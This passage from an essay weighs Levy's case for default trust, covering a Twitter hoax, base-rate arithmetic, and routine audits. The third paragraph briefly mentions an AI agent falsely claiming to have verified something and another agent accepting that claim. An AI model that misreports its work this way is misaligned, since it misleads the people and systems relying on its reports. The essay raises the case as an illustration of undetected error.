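Suspicion spreads because most evidence about honesty is ambiguous. In 2020, the American neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor, whom she had in fact invented, had died of COVID-19. Afterwards, people who had believed in the professor saw many warning signs, such as her use of stock photographs. But a real professor hiding her identity might well have used stock photographs too. Levy concludes that anyone suspicious enough to catch the fake would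 also have rejected many honest people, and that the suspicion would fall hardest on people who are already less likely to be believed because of prejudice.

The argument depends heavily on how common deception is. Suppose a suspicious reader rejects 60% of deceptive statements and 20% of honest ones. If 1% of 1,000 statements are deceptive, she avoids 6 deceptions and loses 198 honest statements. If 40% are deceptive, she avoids 240 deceptions and loses 120 honest statements. Levy accepts this and defends default trust only while fraud stays rare and the network has ways of detecting it.

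The claim that slight distrust tends to become complete distrust is also open to doubt. Levy supports it with plausible examples, not measurements. After AI arrived, employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to cover letters and more to reviews, so people can apparently lower their trust in one sign without abandoning the rest.

The argument is weakest in channels where nobody checks. Levy expects people's background vigilance to adjust as fraud rises, because they learn from discovering that they were fooled. A person who never discovers that a chatbot's answer was wrong learns nothing from the mistake, and neither does an agent that accepts another agent's false claim to have verified something. Undeserved trust in these channels can therefore last for years. This is a reason not to give a private chatbot answer the default trust that suits a scientific journal, at least when a mistake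 would have serious consequences.

People can check a text without suspecting its author, though. Levy calls "trust but verify" a contradiction, and it may well be one between friends, since a parent who installs cameras to watch a babysitter doesn't trust her. But the ministry can compare ten randomly chosen leaflets with their sources every month without accusing any of the officials who wrote them, because the routine applies to everybody. If 5% of the leaflets contain overstatements, the ministry has a 40% chance of picking at least one of them in the first month and a 95% chance within six months.
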